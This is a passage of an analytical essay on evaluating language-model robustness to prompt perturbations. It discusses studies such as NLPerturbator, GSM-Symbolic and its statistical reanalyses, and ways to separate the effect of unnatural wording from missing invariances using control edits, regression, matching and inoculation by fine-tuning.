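In *NLPerturbator*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) asked people about prompts instead of code. They listed 25 ways a request for a program might vary, based on 43 papers and their own experience, and showed respondents an example of each. Of the 57 people who answered, 52 had used language models to write code. For 18 of the 25 variations, "yes" was the most common answer to whether the variation could really occur. Support ranged from 50.0% for repeated words and swapped neighbouring words to 96.2% for synonyms.

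Researchers had used several of the seven rejected kinds of edits in earlier robustness tests. More than 70% of respondents rejected replacing letters with random characters and three ways of scrambling a word's letters. Most also rejected attaching a web address to the prompt, an edit that *Adversarial GLUE* used.

Chen and colleagues then wrote a program to make the 18 realistic kinds of edit to two sets of short Python problems, HumanEval and MBPP, and two of them checked the results. On average, 86.6% of the edited HumanEval prompts and 91.8% of the edited MBPP prompts looked natural. Synonym swaps, which respondents had found the most realistic, did worst, with 21.3% and 41.2%. In one prompt about odd numbers, the program replaced "odd" with "queer". It took its synonyms from WordNet and ignored the intended sense, the same fault that Chiang and Lee found in word-substitution attacks.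 Evaluators need to check the edited items as well as the type of edit, because a program can make unrealistic edits of a kind that people often make.

Chen and colleagues corrected the faulty prompts by hand before testing six open models from 2022 and 2023. The average share of problems solved on the first try fell from 31.8% to 30.9% on HumanEval and from 47.1% to 46.2% on MBPP. The HumanEval drop is about one and a half of its 164 problems. With the corrected synonyms, the average fell by 0.6 points on HumanEval and 0.8 points on MBPP. (The paper gives the synonym averages as 18.3% and 27.7%, but its results for the six models average 31.2% and 46.3%.)

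These drops are far smaller than those in Brittlebench, where word-level edits left one model solving almost none of the HumanEval problems. The models and edits differ, so the two studies are only loosely comparable, but the amount of editing is probably an important reason for the gap. Brittlebench edits very heavily by default, while Chen and colleagues set their rates low enough for the prompts to look natural.

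The largest average drop on MBPP came from changing "Write a function" to "Can you write a function", which lowered the average score from 47.1% to 44.2%. The new wording is good English, so the edit probably caused a distribution shift without any loss of naturalness. Most of these models had learned mainly from code, where descriptions are seldom polite questions. WizardCoder, whose training had included many written instructions, fits this explanation. It lost 1.0 point on MBPP and gained 0.1 on HumanEval, while Code Llama lost 3.6 and 0.7.

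A survey also records only what people believe they and others would type. Logs of real prompts would be better evidence, but they would need careful sampling. Users who reword a request often do so because the first answer was bad, so pairs of prompts taken from such conversations would include too many failures on the first version. Rewording would then appear to improve accuracy even if it had no effect.

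## Can control edits, matching or regression separate the two causes?

Evaluators who can't avoid clumsy or unfamiliar edits can try to estimate how much the unfamiliarity lowers scores and subtract that effect. They can measure how much each edit disturbed its item and adjust for that in a regression. They can also match edits that disturbed the text equally and compare only those, or run a control edit that disturbs the text as much as the tested edit but leaves the tested feature unchanged.

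Regression has had its most thorough trial on GSM-Symbolic, where the suspected nuisance is a distribution shift without a loss of naturalness.

### New numbers in old problems

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 problems from the GSM8K test set into templates. In a problem about a child's toys, for example, the numbers of building blocks, stuffed animals and bouncy balls became variables. Each variable has a permitted range, and extra conditions ensure that the answers are whole numbers. A program then filled in each template 50 times, producing 5,000 new problems. The researchers read ten random variants of each template and rechecked any problem that fewer than two models had solved.

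Mirzadeh and colleagues tested 25 models. For 21 of them, accuracy on the original 100 problems was above the centre of the scores on the 50 new sets, often by more than one standard deviation. Changing only the names mattered less than changing the numbers. They mention that the original problems may have leaked into the training data, but they also hypothesise that the models can't reason logically and imitate solution steps from their training. This hypothesis is about a missing invariance, since a model that has worked out how to solve a problem should be able to solve it with other numbers.

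The argument only works if the new numbers are no harder to calculate with. Mirzadeh and colleagues say they kept the ranges close to those in GSM8K because they wanted to test reasoning, not arithmetic.

### Were the new numbers larger?

*Towards more rigorous evaluations* (Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov, 2024; published as a blog post by the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025) identifies a flaw in the numbers for the word problem about toys that Mirzadeh and colleagues printed as an example. The original problem has 62 toys, 14 of them bouncy balls. The template draws the total from 100 to 500 and the number of bouncy balls from 85 to 200, so it can never reproduce the original.

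Ivanova and colleagues then estimated how much the larger numbers might lower accuracy. They tested two models on plain addition and fitted a regression that predicts accuracy from the number of digits and the number of carries. By this estimate, Phi-3.5-mini would get all three calculations in the toy problem right 82.1% of the time with the published ranges, and 86.6% with smaller ranges that include the original values. The 4.5-point difference is most of the 5.9 points this model had lost on GSM-Symbolic. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the difference was only 0.8 points.

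The Phi-3.5 estimate is probably too high. It implies that the model gets about one in twenty small additions wrong, but the model solved 88% of the original word problems, which usually take several steps. The estimate is also based on only one template out of 100. Still, it shows that a model could lose several points on new numbers without misunderstanding any problem.

Ivanova and colleagues also checked whether the published drops were larger than chance would produce. At 88% accuracy on 100 problems, the standard error is about 3.2 points, so a drop of 5.9 points is not clearly different from zero. Three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the new problems and one did significantly better. When Ivanova and colleagues pooled seven models at a time, to avoid counting closely related models twice, they found weak evidence of a general decline. They had only the published averages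 and recommended repeating the analysis with results for each template.

### A regression with a term for each problem

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, carried out that analysis. They reran 20 of the open models and fitted two regressions to each model's answers. In the notation of statistical software, the formulas are

Correct ~ Variant + (1 | Id)

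and

Correct ~ Variant + γ_c + (1 | Id).

Written out in full, the second one is

ln[p / (1 − p)] = a + b·Variant + c·γ_c + u_Id.

Here p is the probability of a correct answer, and Variant is 1 for a new problem and 0 for an original. Id identifies the template. The first formula is the same without the term c·γ_c.

The variable γ measures how large the numbers in a problem are. It is the sum of the base-10 logarithms of all the whole numbers written in digits. A problem containing 24 and 3 has a γ of 1.38 + 0.48 = 1.86, and the same problem with 240 and 30 has a γ of 3.86. The subscript c means that the average has been subtracted.

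The term u_Id is a random effect that gives each template its own level of difficulty, and the regression assumes that these levels follow a bell curve. Without it, the regression would treat 50 variants of one problem as 50 independent pieces of evidence. If a model can't handle percentages, it may fail all 50 variants of a percentage problem, but those failures are closer to one piece of evidence than to 50. Problems also differ greatly in difficulty. For Gemma 2 9B, the random effect has a standard deviation of 3.2, so the odds of a correct answer are about 24 times higher on a problem one standard deviation easier than average.

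The formula assumes that new numbers change the odds by the same factor in every template, which is unlikely. Długosz and colleagues partly make up for this by refitting the regression 2,000 times on random draws of whole templates. If the effect is much stronger in some templates than in others, the results vary more from draw to draw, which widens the confidence interval.

### How much of the drop was due to number size?

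The numbers in the new problems were systematically larger. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic was 0.12, meaning that the share of numbers up to a given size differs by as much as 12 percentage points between the two sets. This contradicts the original paper's appendix, which Długosz and colleagues quote as saying that "overall, the range of numbers does not increase significantly". Their p-value of less than 0.001 is probably too small, because their test treats every number as independent even though 50 variants take their numbers from the same ranges.

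Nineteen of the 20 models did worse on the new problems, and the average drop was 5.3 points. Only eight of the drops were statistically significant, and the table shows these. An odds ratio of 0.5 means the odds of a correct answer are half as high on a new problem as on its original.

| Model | Original problems (%) | New problems (%) | Odds ratio | Odds ratio, adjusted for number size | Still significant? |
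|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 60.0 | 39.7 | 0.23 | 0.31 | Yes |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 87.0 | 79.4 | 0.33 | 0.59 | No |
| Gemma 2B | 19.0 | 12.0 | 0.42 | 0.49 | No |
| Gemma 2 9B | 69.0 | 61.1 | 0.43 | 0.40 | Yes |
| Mathstral 7B | 82.0 | 75.1 | 0.47 | 0.49 | Yes |
| Llama 3 8B | 55.0 | 47.4 | 0.49 | 0.45 | Yes |
| Gemma 7B, instruction-tuned | 31.0 | 22.8 | 0.50 | 0.58 | No |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 36.0 | 27.5 | 0.50 | 0.66 | No |

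Four of the eight drops are no longer significant after the adjustment, but all eight remain, with adjusted odds ratios well below 1. On the regression's logarithmic scale, number size accounts for about half of the effect in Phi-3.5-mini and 40% in Mistral, but only about a fifth in the two Gemma models that lost significance. Gemma 2B's odds ratio barely changed, although its p-value rose from 0.030 to 0.081. The loss of significance in half of the drops therefore doesn't show that number size explains them.

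The count of eight out of 20 also reflects the size of the test as much as the models. Each template has only one original, so accuracy on the originals is always based on 100 answers. Mathstral's drop of 6.9 points was barely significant, while Llama 3 8B Instruct's drop of 7.1 points was not significant. Smaller drops, even if real, were unlikely to reach significance. After a correction for testing 20 models, only Phi-2's drop remained significant. These results don't support a general claim that language models can't reason, but they also don't show that most of the models were unaffected.

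The rerun also casts doubt on two of the four significant results in the earlier blog post. Gemma 7B and its instruction-tuned version have identical published scores on the new problems, as do the two Llama 3 8B models, which suggests a copying error. In the rerun, Gemma 7B lost 0.3 points instead of 24.4, and Llama 3 8B lost 7.6 points instead of gaining 13.6.

### Taking the arithmetic away

Długosz and colleagues also tested the role of arithmetic directly. They had the eight models write a short Python program for each problem and then ran the programs, so the models no longer had to calculate anything. Number size then had no significant effect in any of the models. Phi-2's 20-point drop disappeared, with accuracy of 63.0% on the original problems and 66.6% on the new ones.

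This result fits poorly with the regression, which attributed only about a fifth of Phi-2's drop to number size. One likely reason is that γ is a crude measure that ignores fractions, decimals and whether an addition needs carrying. When a regression adjusts for a factor using a crude measure, it removes only part of that factor's effect, and the rest looks like an effect of the edit. Writing a program may also help in other ways, such as making the model name each quantity, so the experiment could overstate the role of arithmetic.

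Changing the prompt also had side effects. Długosz and colleagues tried two other formats that reworded the worked examples at the start of the prompt. Llama 3 8B's accuracy on the original problems fell from 55% to 21% with one format and 16% with the other, largely because it often gave no answer. A smaller drop in accuracy from original to new problems therefore means little in these formats.

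All 20 models have between 2 and 27 billion parameters, and none is recent. Some newer evidence covers a different part of the original paper, in which Mirzadeh and colleagues added an irrelevant clause to each problem and GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.0%. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a blog post, repeated this test with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The original clauses were never released, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new ones for 945 problems. The drops in accuracy closely resembled those in the original paper.

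Many of the clauses turned out to be relevant. One said that three of a player's baskets had later been confirmed as two-pointers instead of three-pointers, which plausibly changes the total. GPT-5.5 judged only 117 of the 945 clauses irrelevant, and on those problems the models lost between 0 and 2 points, with no loss distinguishable from zero. A second, less strict model judged 36% of the clauses irrelevant, and the result was the same. A sample of 117 problems is large enough to detect a 30-point drop but too small to reliably detect a drop of 2 or 3 points.

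### Why adjusting for naturalness is delicate

Długosz and colleagues call the larger numbers a confound. A confounder influences both which items get the treatment and their outcomes. For example, if a program edited only the long questions in a benchmark, length would be a confounder, because long questions may be harder anyway. Adjusting for length would give a better estimate of the edits' effect.

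Number size in GSM-Symbolic is a mediator, a step on the path from the edit to the error, because the templates themselves made the numbers larger. Naturalness is usually a mediator too. A program swaps "strong" for "brawny", the swap makes the sentence odd, and the oddness may cause the error. Adjusting for a mediator removes the part of the edit's effect that passes through it and leaves the rest, called the direct effect.

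Let A(e, m) be the accuracy on a set of items, where e is 1 if the tested feature has been edited and 0 if not, and m is the naturalness of the text. Let m₀ be the naturalness of the originals and m₁ that of the edited items. The accuracy drop then splits into two parts:

A(0, m₀) − A(1, m₁) = [A(0, m₀) − A(1, m₀)] + [A(1, m₀) − A(1, m₁)].

The first bracket is the direct effect and the second is the effect that passes through naturalness. The difficulty is A(1, m₀), the accuracy on items that have the tested edit but are as natural as the originals. Nobody has observed those items, so the evaluator has to estimate the accuracy from other items, and the estimate depends on several assumptions:

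- Nothing else influences both the loss of naturalness and the errors. Long reviews violate this, because one odd word hardly raises their perplexity and they also contain more clues to the verdict. The model may survive the edit because of the clues.
- The edit has no other effect that goes along with the loss of naturalness. When a program replaces "funny" with "risible", the word is rare and the correct label has changed as well. A regression would blame the rarity for both.
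- The measure of naturalness is good enough. If perplexity misses half of what makes a sentence odd to the model, the other half ends up in the direct effect.
- Some edited items really are about as natural as their originals. If every edit doubles the perplexity, the regression has to guess what would happen without that increase, and the guess depends entirely on the shape of the curve.
- Naturalness matters as much in edited text as in unedited text, or the regression includes a term that lets the two differ.

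Applying the edits at random would not be enough to meet the first assumption. Randomisation makes the edited and unedited items comparable, but the items that became odd may still differ in other ways from those that didn't.

The direct effect also includes changed answers, harder tasks and lost memorisation, as well as any missing invariance, unless the evaluator has ruled these out. For some edits, the direct effect has no clear meaning. A misspelt word is unnatural because it is misspelt, so nobody can measure the effect of a typing error while holding naturalness constant.

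GSM-Symbolic lets an evaluator avoid some of these problems, which few other test sets do. Each template has 50 variants with different numbers but the same wording and steps, so an evaluator can see how number size affects accuracy within a single template. The published regression mixes this comparison with differences between templates. Because γ is a sum, a problem with six numbers has a higher γ than one with two, and it is probably harder for other reasons. The random effect absorbs some of this difference but not necessarily all of it. Subtracting each template's average γ from its variants' γ values would remove the difference between templates.

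### A worked example

Suppose an evaluator tests whether a classifier can handle synonyms. The classifier gets 90% of 1,000 film reviews right. When a program replaces the words that express each review's verdict with synonyms, accuracy falls 12 points to 78%. The evaluator measures how much the edits raised each review's perplexity and splits the reviews in half by that increase.

| Reviews | Accuracy on originals (%) | Accuracy on edited versions (%) | Drop (points) |
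|---|---|---|---|
| 500 whose perplexity barely rises | 90 | 86 | 4 |
| 500 whose perplexity rises clearly | 90 | 70 | 20 |
| All 1,000 | 90 | 78 | 12 |

In the first half, naturalness is nearly constant and the drop is 4 points. If the second half would also have lost 4 points with equally natural edits, the direct effect is 4 points and the other 8 are due to the loss of naturalness. In the notation above, A(0, m₀) is 90, A(1, m₀) is 86 and A(1, m₁) is 78.

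The result changes if the originals in the two halves were not equally easy. Suppose the classifier got 95% of the originals right in the first half and 85% in the second. The average is still 90%, and the accuracies on the edited versions are unchanged. But the drops are now 9 and 15 points, so 9 of the 12 points remain in the half where naturalness is nearly constant. An evaluator who knew only the overall accuracy of 90% would have reported 4 points instead of 9.

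A small rise in perplexity can also account for part of the accuracy drop. Suppose log perplexity rises by an average of 0.05 in the first half and 0.45 in the second, while accuracy drops by 4 points in the first and 20 in the second. The extra 0.40 then goes with 16 extra points of accuracy drop, or 40 points per unit. If the relationship is linear, the rise in the first half accounts for 2 of its 4 points, and the direct effect is only 2 points. Two groups are too few to check whether the relationship is linear, so it is better to use five or ten if the benchmark is large enough.

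The estimate is also imprecise. If the 4-point drop in the first half comes from 30 predictions that changed from right to wrong and 10 that changed from wrong to right, its 95% confidence interval is about 1.5 to 6.5 points.

### Adding a control edit

Suppose the evaluator also runs a control edit on the same 1,000 reviews. The program leaves the verdict alone and replaces other words, such as "film" with "photoplay", choosing substitutes that raise the perplexity by the same amount as in the tested edit. The control edit lowers accuracy by 9 points, from 90% to 81%. The tested edit lowered it by 12, leaving 3 points to attribute to the synonyms.

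The two estimates, 4 and 3 points, might differ for several reasons, including chance. If the classifier gets only the control version right for 80 reviews and only the tested version right for 50, the 3-point difference has a confidence interval from about 0.8 to 5.2 points, which includes 4.

The estimates also cover different reviews, since the 4-point estimate uses only the half that could be edited without much damage and the 3-point estimate uses the whole set. If short, blunt reviews are hard to edit smoothly and the classifier handles synonyms worse in them, the 4-point estimate will be too low for the whole benchmark.

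When the two causes overlap, subtracting the control's drop from the total drop underestimates the effect of the missing invariance. If odd wording already makes the classifier get a review wrong, the missing invariance can't lower accuracy on that review any further. Suppose accuracy starts at 90%, odd wording spoils 10% of the correct answers (9 points), and the missing invariance independently spoils 4.4% of them (4 points). Accuracy with both is then 90% × 0.9 × 0.956, or about 77.4%. The total drop is 12.6 points, and subtracting the control's 9 leaves 3.6 instead of 4.

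The most serious possible problem is a bad control. If "photoplay" confuses the classifier about what the review is describing, the control hurts performance in a way the tested edit doesn't, and the evaluator subtracts too much. If the control disturbs the text less than the tested edit does, the evaluator subtracts too little. Equal perplexity doesn't rule out either error, because perplexity doesn't distinguish rare words from misplaced ones.

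Both methods can be wrong, but they depend on different assumptions. The split by perplexity assumes that the two halves are comparable. The control edit doesn't need that assumption because it uses the same reviews throughout, but it does assume that the edit is a fair substitute for the disturbance. If the two estimates were 4 and 11 points instead of 4 and 3, at least one of these assumptions would be false.

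### When random words do more harm than insults

In *Prompt PerturbAItions*, Shimgekar, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested whether rude prompts make language models less accurate. They added one word to the end of each of 900 questions from three benchmarks. The word was polite ("please"), mildly toxic ("silly"), moderately toxic ("idiot") or obscene. They also included random words such as "banana" and "quantum", which work as a control because they disturb the question without being rude.

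The table shows accuracy drops in percentage points, calculated from the published accuracies. Negative figures are gains.

| Model | Accuracy without an added word (%) | Random word | Mildly toxic word | Highly toxic word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 64.7 | 4.4 | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.1 | 13.2 | −0.5 | 12.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 24.4 | 8.7 | 8.5 | 8.8 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 26.0 | 6.5 | 1.6 | 3.9 |
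| Llama 3.2 1B | 11.1 | 1.1 | −0.4 | −0.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 28.7 | 3.6 | 0.9 | 2.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 33.9 | 3.5 | 4.1 | 3.1 |

Random words did more harm than mildly toxic words in six of the seven models. They also did more harm than highly toxic words in every model except Gemma, where the difference was a tenth of a point. These results show no sign that rudeness does more harm than other stray words. Without the random-word control, an evaluator would have seen GPT-5-nano lose 2.7 points when users swear at it and might have concluded that rudeness impairs its reasoning.

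Shimgekar and colleagues nonetheless conclude that toxicity makes the disturbance worse, because the drop grew with the level of toxicity in four models. The random words don't settle this, because they don't match the insults well. People are much more likely to end a question with "idiot" than with "banana", and a random noun could also look like part of the question or a suggested answer. The average drop was 5.9 points for random words and 4.6 for highly toxic ones, so subtracting one from the other would imply that high toxicity improves accuracy by 1.3 points. It is more likely that the random words disturbed the questions more. A better control would use neutral words that are about as expected at the end of a question as the insults are.

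Much of the harm also came from limiting the models to one-token answers, which left them no room to work through a problem or to ignore a stray word. When Shimgekar and colleagues let them answer freely, the average drop from random words shrank to 1.5 points, and most effects were no longer significant. Random words still did more harm than mildly toxic ones in all seven models, though often by less than a point.

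The position of the word also affected accuracy. Gemma lost 35% of its original accuracy when mildly toxic words came at the end of the question and 12% when they came in the middle. When they came at the start, its accuracy rose by 2%. A control edit should therefore change the text in the same place as the tested edit.

### Sham passages of equal length

Du (2026), in *What Would Fix This RAG Failure?*, used controls that match the tested edits in both length and position. Like Perçin and colleagues, Du studied systems that retrieve passages and pass them to a language model. Du took questions that such a system had answered wrongly and tried two repairs, adding passages with the missing evidence and deleting passages that didn't help.

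Each repair also changes the length of the prompt. In one sample, adding evidence made the prompt about 57 tokens longer, and deleting passages made it about 451 tokens shorter. A shorter prompt might help a model whatever the deleted passages contained. Du therefore made sham versions of both repairs. One added irrelevant passages from other questions instead of the missing evidence. The other replaced the unhelpful passages with different material of the same length in the same positions. The matched prompts differed in length by less than 0.2 tokens on average.

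Adding real evidence repaired 22.3 percentage points more of the failures than adding sham passages (95% confidence interval 18.1 to 26.7, from 382 failures). For deletion, the difference was 10.1 points (7.7 to 12.6, from 636 failures). In a separate sample with no sham comparison, adding evidence repaired 32.8% of the failures and deletion repaired 13.6%. The gap between these figures and the matched ones doesn't measure the effect of length, because they come from different samples of questions.

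The shams solve a problem that perturbation tests share, even though these repairs, unlike perturbations, are meant to change the model's answer. The study used only questions that the model had initially answered wrong. Almost any change to the prompt will turn some wrong answers into right ones, just as almost any change will turn some right answers into wrong ones on a benchmark that a model does well on. The sham measures how often that happens without the ingredient being tested.

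Du matched the number of tokens but not how predictable the tokens were. A passage from an unrelated question is probably more surprising than one about the right topic. If surprising text distracts the model, the sham for added evidence does some harm of its own, and the 22.3-point figure is somewhat too high. A test of naturalness would also have to match the passages on surprisal.

Du also combined the two repairs, so many questions appear in four versions: unchanged, with evidence added, with passages deleted, and with both changes. Evaluators could build perturbation tests the same way, with neither edit, only the tested edit, only the control edit, or both. The version with both edits would show directly whether the two kinds of damage overlap, whereas the subtraction in the worked example has to assume they don't.

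### Matching on probability

If a program can generate several tested edits and several control edits for each item, the evaluator can choose one of each that raise surprisal by the same amount. FreqBLiMP similarly used equally rare words in both sentences of a pair. Matching avoids assumptions about how accuracy varies with surprisal. But it discards every item without a good pair, so, as with fluency filters, the result may not hold for the rest of the benchmark.

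A harder test reverses the usual relationship between two properties instead of holding one constant. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, used this approach to test whether models represent grammar separately from probability. Grammatical sentences are usually more probable than ungrammatical ones, so something that appears to detect grammar may only detect probability.

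Li and Kim studied 25 open models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters. A model turns each sentence into a long list of numbers, x, which later steps use to predict the next token. The researchers averaged these lists over a set of grammatical sentences to get μ₁, and over a set of ungrammatical ones to get μ₀. The difference between the averages is

θ = μ₁ − μ₀.

A very simple classifier, called a probe, multiplied each new sentence's numbers by those in θ and added up the products. It classified the sentence as grammatical if the total was positive. A probe this simple can succeed only if the model already separates the two kinds of sentence.

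For the reversed test, they calculated θ from the least probable 20% of the grammatical sentences and the most probable 20% of the ungrammatical ones, then tested the probe on other kinds of sentences with other grammatical errors. A probe that had learned only probability would have learned it backwards, and should have done no better than chance. Instead, compared with training on ordinary sentences, accuracy fell by at most 3.19 points in any of the 25 models and rose by up to 6.12 points in some.

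This is strong evidence that the probes don't depend mainly on probability. It doesn't show that the models use the information when they answer questions, and a model can represent grammar correctly and still fail on an odd sentence.

Evaluators could apply the same reversal to a perturbed benchmark by comparing the lowest-perplexity edited items with the highest-perplexity originals. If accuracy were still lower on the edited items, perplexity could not be the reason, because the edited items would have lower perplexity than the originals. The two groups would contain different questions, though, so evaluators would need to know how hard each question is, perhaps from the accuracy of several other models on its original version.

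Removing one difference also leaves the others in place. Li and Kim found that probes trained on grammar sometimes picked up other properties, such as whether the event in a sentence is plausible. About 11% of the probes succeeded on sets testing such properties, compared with 56% on other grammatical errors. Two edits in a perturbation test can similarly have the same surprisal but differ in plausibility, clarity or how much the answer depends on the changed word.

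## When does a failure on unnatural text count against the model?

Even if a control edit shows that most of an accuracy drop comes from unfamiliar wording, evaluators still have to decide whether to count the drop against the model. A classifier that fails on "brawny" reviews may recover after seeing a few examples of such writing, or it may keep failing however many it sees. People may fail on the same reviews too. The decision also depends on whether the evaluator wants to measure performance in ordinary use, measure performance under attack, or test for a particular ability.

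### Brief training on the edited text

Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, proposed a test that exposes a model to a small dose of the text it fails on:

1. Train the model on the original data and measure its accuracy on original and edited test items.
2. Continue the training on a small number of other edited items, up to 1,000. Stop when accuracy on a separate set of originals no longer improves.
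3. Measure both accuracies again.

Let o₀ and p₀ be the accuracies on original and edited items before the exposure, and p₁ the accuracy on edited items afterwards. The share of the gap that closes is

c = (p₁ − p₀) / (o₀ − p₀).

Suppose a classifier gets 90% of the original film reviews right and 78% of the edited ones. After training on 100 edited reviews, it gets 88% of the edited ones right. It has recovered 10 of the 12 percentage points it lost, so c is 10/12, or 83%. The evaluator also has to retest the classifier on the original reviews, because a model can improve on edited text by getting worse at ordinary text.

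If the accuracy gap between the original and edited sets closes and accuracy on the originals holds, Liu and colleagues attribute the failure to the training data, which lacked variety. If neither accuracy changes, they attribute it to the model, which couldn't adapt. If accuracy on the originals falls, the edited set probably conflicts with the original data, for example because it has a different mix of correct answers.

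They tried this on five sets of inference questions and on Adversarial SQuAD, which adds a misleading sentence to the end of each reading passage. The table shows results for ESIM, an inference model from 2017, except in the last row, which is for BiDAF, a reading-comprehension model of similar age.

| Test set | Edit | Gap after exposure | Accuracy on originals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | "And true is true" added to the hypothesis | Over 90% closed with 100 examples | Stays high |
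| Negation | "And false is not true" added to the hypothesis | Over 90% closed with 100 examples | Stays high |
| Spelling errors | Misspelt words | Mostly remains | Unchanged |
| Length mismatch | "And true is true" added five times to the premise | Mostly remains | Unchanged |
| Numerical reasoning | New questions about quantities | Fully closed with 100 examples | Falls substantially |
| Adversarial SQuAD | Misleading sentence added | Over 60% closed with 400 examples | Falls by 7% |

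The word-overlap and negation results are good evidence that unfamiliarity caused the failures. One hundred examples are less than 0.03% of ESIM's original training set, far too few to teach it much about language. It presumably learned to ignore a phrase that was absent from that set.

The spelling result is harder to interpret. The phrase "and true is true" never changes, but 1,000 examples contain only a small fraction of all possible misspellings, so training may have included too few of them. A misspelling can also destroy information that no amount of training will restore. Liu and colleagues gave ESIM access to the individual letters of each word, which didn't help, so they could rule out a lack of that access as the explanation. The length-mismatch result is weak evidence either way, because the gap for ESIM was only 2.5% to begin with.

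The recoveries may be slightly overstated because, for each number of examples, Liu and colleagues tried several learning rates and reported the one that did best on the edited test items.

### Learning the quirks of the test

An obvious objection is that the model may learn a trick that works only on the edited set. This almost certainly happened with numerical reasoning. Three crude rules get 82% of that set right without any arithmetic:

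- If neither sentence contains "more than" or "less than", answer "contradiction". This is right for all 1,235 such items.
- If the hypothesis contains either phrase, answer "neutral". This is right for 2,532 of 2,664 items.
- Otherwise answer "entailment". This is right for 2,466 of the remaining 3,697 items.

A model trained on Adversarial SQuAD could similarly learn to ignore the last sentence of every passage. *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation* (2024) raises the same concern and notes that most follow-up work had studied inference questions instead of question answering.

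Liu and colleagues reply that the test itself exposes such tricks, because a model that relies on them will do worse on the originals. This is true only when the trick conflicts with the original task. Ignoring "and true is true" doesn't lower accuracy on ordinary questions, which never contain it, so accuracy on the originals can't show whether the model learned to ignore irrelevant clauses in general or only that phrase.

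A fall in accuracy on the original test set can also mislead. Gupta, Bhat and colleagues (2021), in *Is My Model Using the Right Evidence?*, tested RoBERTa on statements about tables of facts from Wikipedia. The model had to decide whether the table supported the statement, contradicted it or left it open ("neutral"). After further training on 100 edited examples, its accuracy on the original test set fell from 74.88% to 67.44%. But the editing method excluded neutral statements, and accuracy on the original statements that weren't neutral fell only from 68.94% to 68.05%. If a third of the test items were neutral, accuracy on those must have fallen by about 20 points. The model had probably learned to stop answering "neutral". Liu and colleagues warn that their test is uninformative when the edited examples have a lopsided set of answers.

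A better check is to train on one kind of edit and test on another. In *Evaluating Concurrent Robustness of Language Models Across Diverse Challenge Sets*, Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2023) did this with RoBERTa on the same kind of task, using 500 training examples for each kind of edit. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Extra training on | Originals | Typing errors | Paraphrases | Negation | Numbers | Locations |
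|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.7 | 57.3 | 67.1 | 46.9 | 67.2 | 70.2 |
| Typing errors | 75.3 | 59.2 | 68.3 | 43.7 | 64.3 | 66.0 |
| Paraphrases | 73.6 | 58.3 | 66.8 | 40.8 | 70.3 | 67.8 |
| Negation | 66.9 | 52.8 | 62.4 | 71.9 | 69.6 | 69.7 |
| Numbers | 62.1 | 47.3 | 57.6 | 49.6 | 85.4 | 83.0 |
| Locations | 55.8 | 47.4 | 53.5 | 53.9 | 84.6 | 86.1 |

Training on changed numbers raised accuracy on changed locations by nearly 13 points, although changed numbers contain no information about places, and lowered accuracy on the originals by more than 10. A quirk shared by the two edited sets would explain both results. In the example that Gupta and colleagues print, changing the number or the location turns a supported statement into a contradicted one, so a model could do well on either set by answering "contradiction" more often. The gap remained after training on typing errors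 or paraphrases, which keep the right answer in that example. Accuracy on the same kind of edit changed by only +1.9 and −0.3 points, respectively.

The film-review test is also hard to interpret because training on reviews that replace "strong" with "brawny" both makes the rare word familiar and teaches the classifier that it is praise. An evaluator could instead train the classifier on reviews that replace "film" with "photoplay" and test it on the "brawny" reviews. If accuracy recovers, the classifier probably failed because it was unfamiliar with odd vocabulary in general. If accuracy recovers only after training on words that express a verdict, such as "brawny", the classifier had not learned those synonyms.

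### Examples in the prompt

Most people use large language models without further training, so the nearest equivalent is to put examples of the edited text in the prompt, with their correct answers. Gupta and colleagues call this inoculation via prompting. Their prompts describe the edit and include worked examples of both original and edited items. This method doesn't change the model's weights and uses very few examples, so it is less likely to teach a new ability, but it may also be too weak to remove a failure that training would fix.

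In *Noisy Exemplars Make Large Language Models More Robust*, Zheng and Saparov (2023) edited questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by adding typing errors, swapping in synonyms, repeating a sentence, or adding a sentence that gave an intermediate result. When the prompt contained one ordinary worked example or none, synonym swaps lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy by 9.7 to 12.2 points, and typing errors lowered it by 3.4 to 4.4. Zheng and Saparov suspect the synonyms did more harm because they produced phrases such as "three repasts per day".

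Zheng and Saparov then gave GPT-3.5 eight worked examples and varied how many contained the same edit as the test question. Using the edit in all eight examples instead of none raised accuracy by an average of 3.5 points (range 1.1 to 11.4) for every edit except typing errors, where it didn't help. Zheng and Saparov suggest that the training data already contained many typing errors. If so, unfamiliarity explains little of the drop in accuracy from typing errors, and lost information is a more likely cause.

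This part of the experiment used only edited questions. Without results on the original questions, it is hard to tell whether the edited examples fixed a specific weakness or were better prompts in general. An evaluator should test all four combinations of ordinary or edited examples with ordinary or edited questions.

Results are mixed on whether edited examples help with slot filling, the task of picking out details such as a date or destination from a request. In *Revisit Input Perturbation Problems for LLMs* (2023), ten edited examples worked best on edited requests when each example was a whole request, but ten clean ones worked best when each was a single entity. *DemoNSF* (2023) found that edited examples helped ChatGPT with small, local damage but left much room for improvement when the edit disrupted the meaning of the request. Even when examples show a model what kind of damage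 to expect, they can't restore information that the damage removed.

These models all date from 2023 or earlier. Current models accept far longer prompts, so the same test could now use hundreds of examples instead of eight.

### Training on text with missing words

In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) exposed the classifier to much more unnatural text. They worked on the same kind of word-deletion test as Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh, but trained the classifier on texts with gaps instead of filling the gaps with fluent words. Each item appeared twice in its batch, once intact and once with most of its words removed at random, under the same label.

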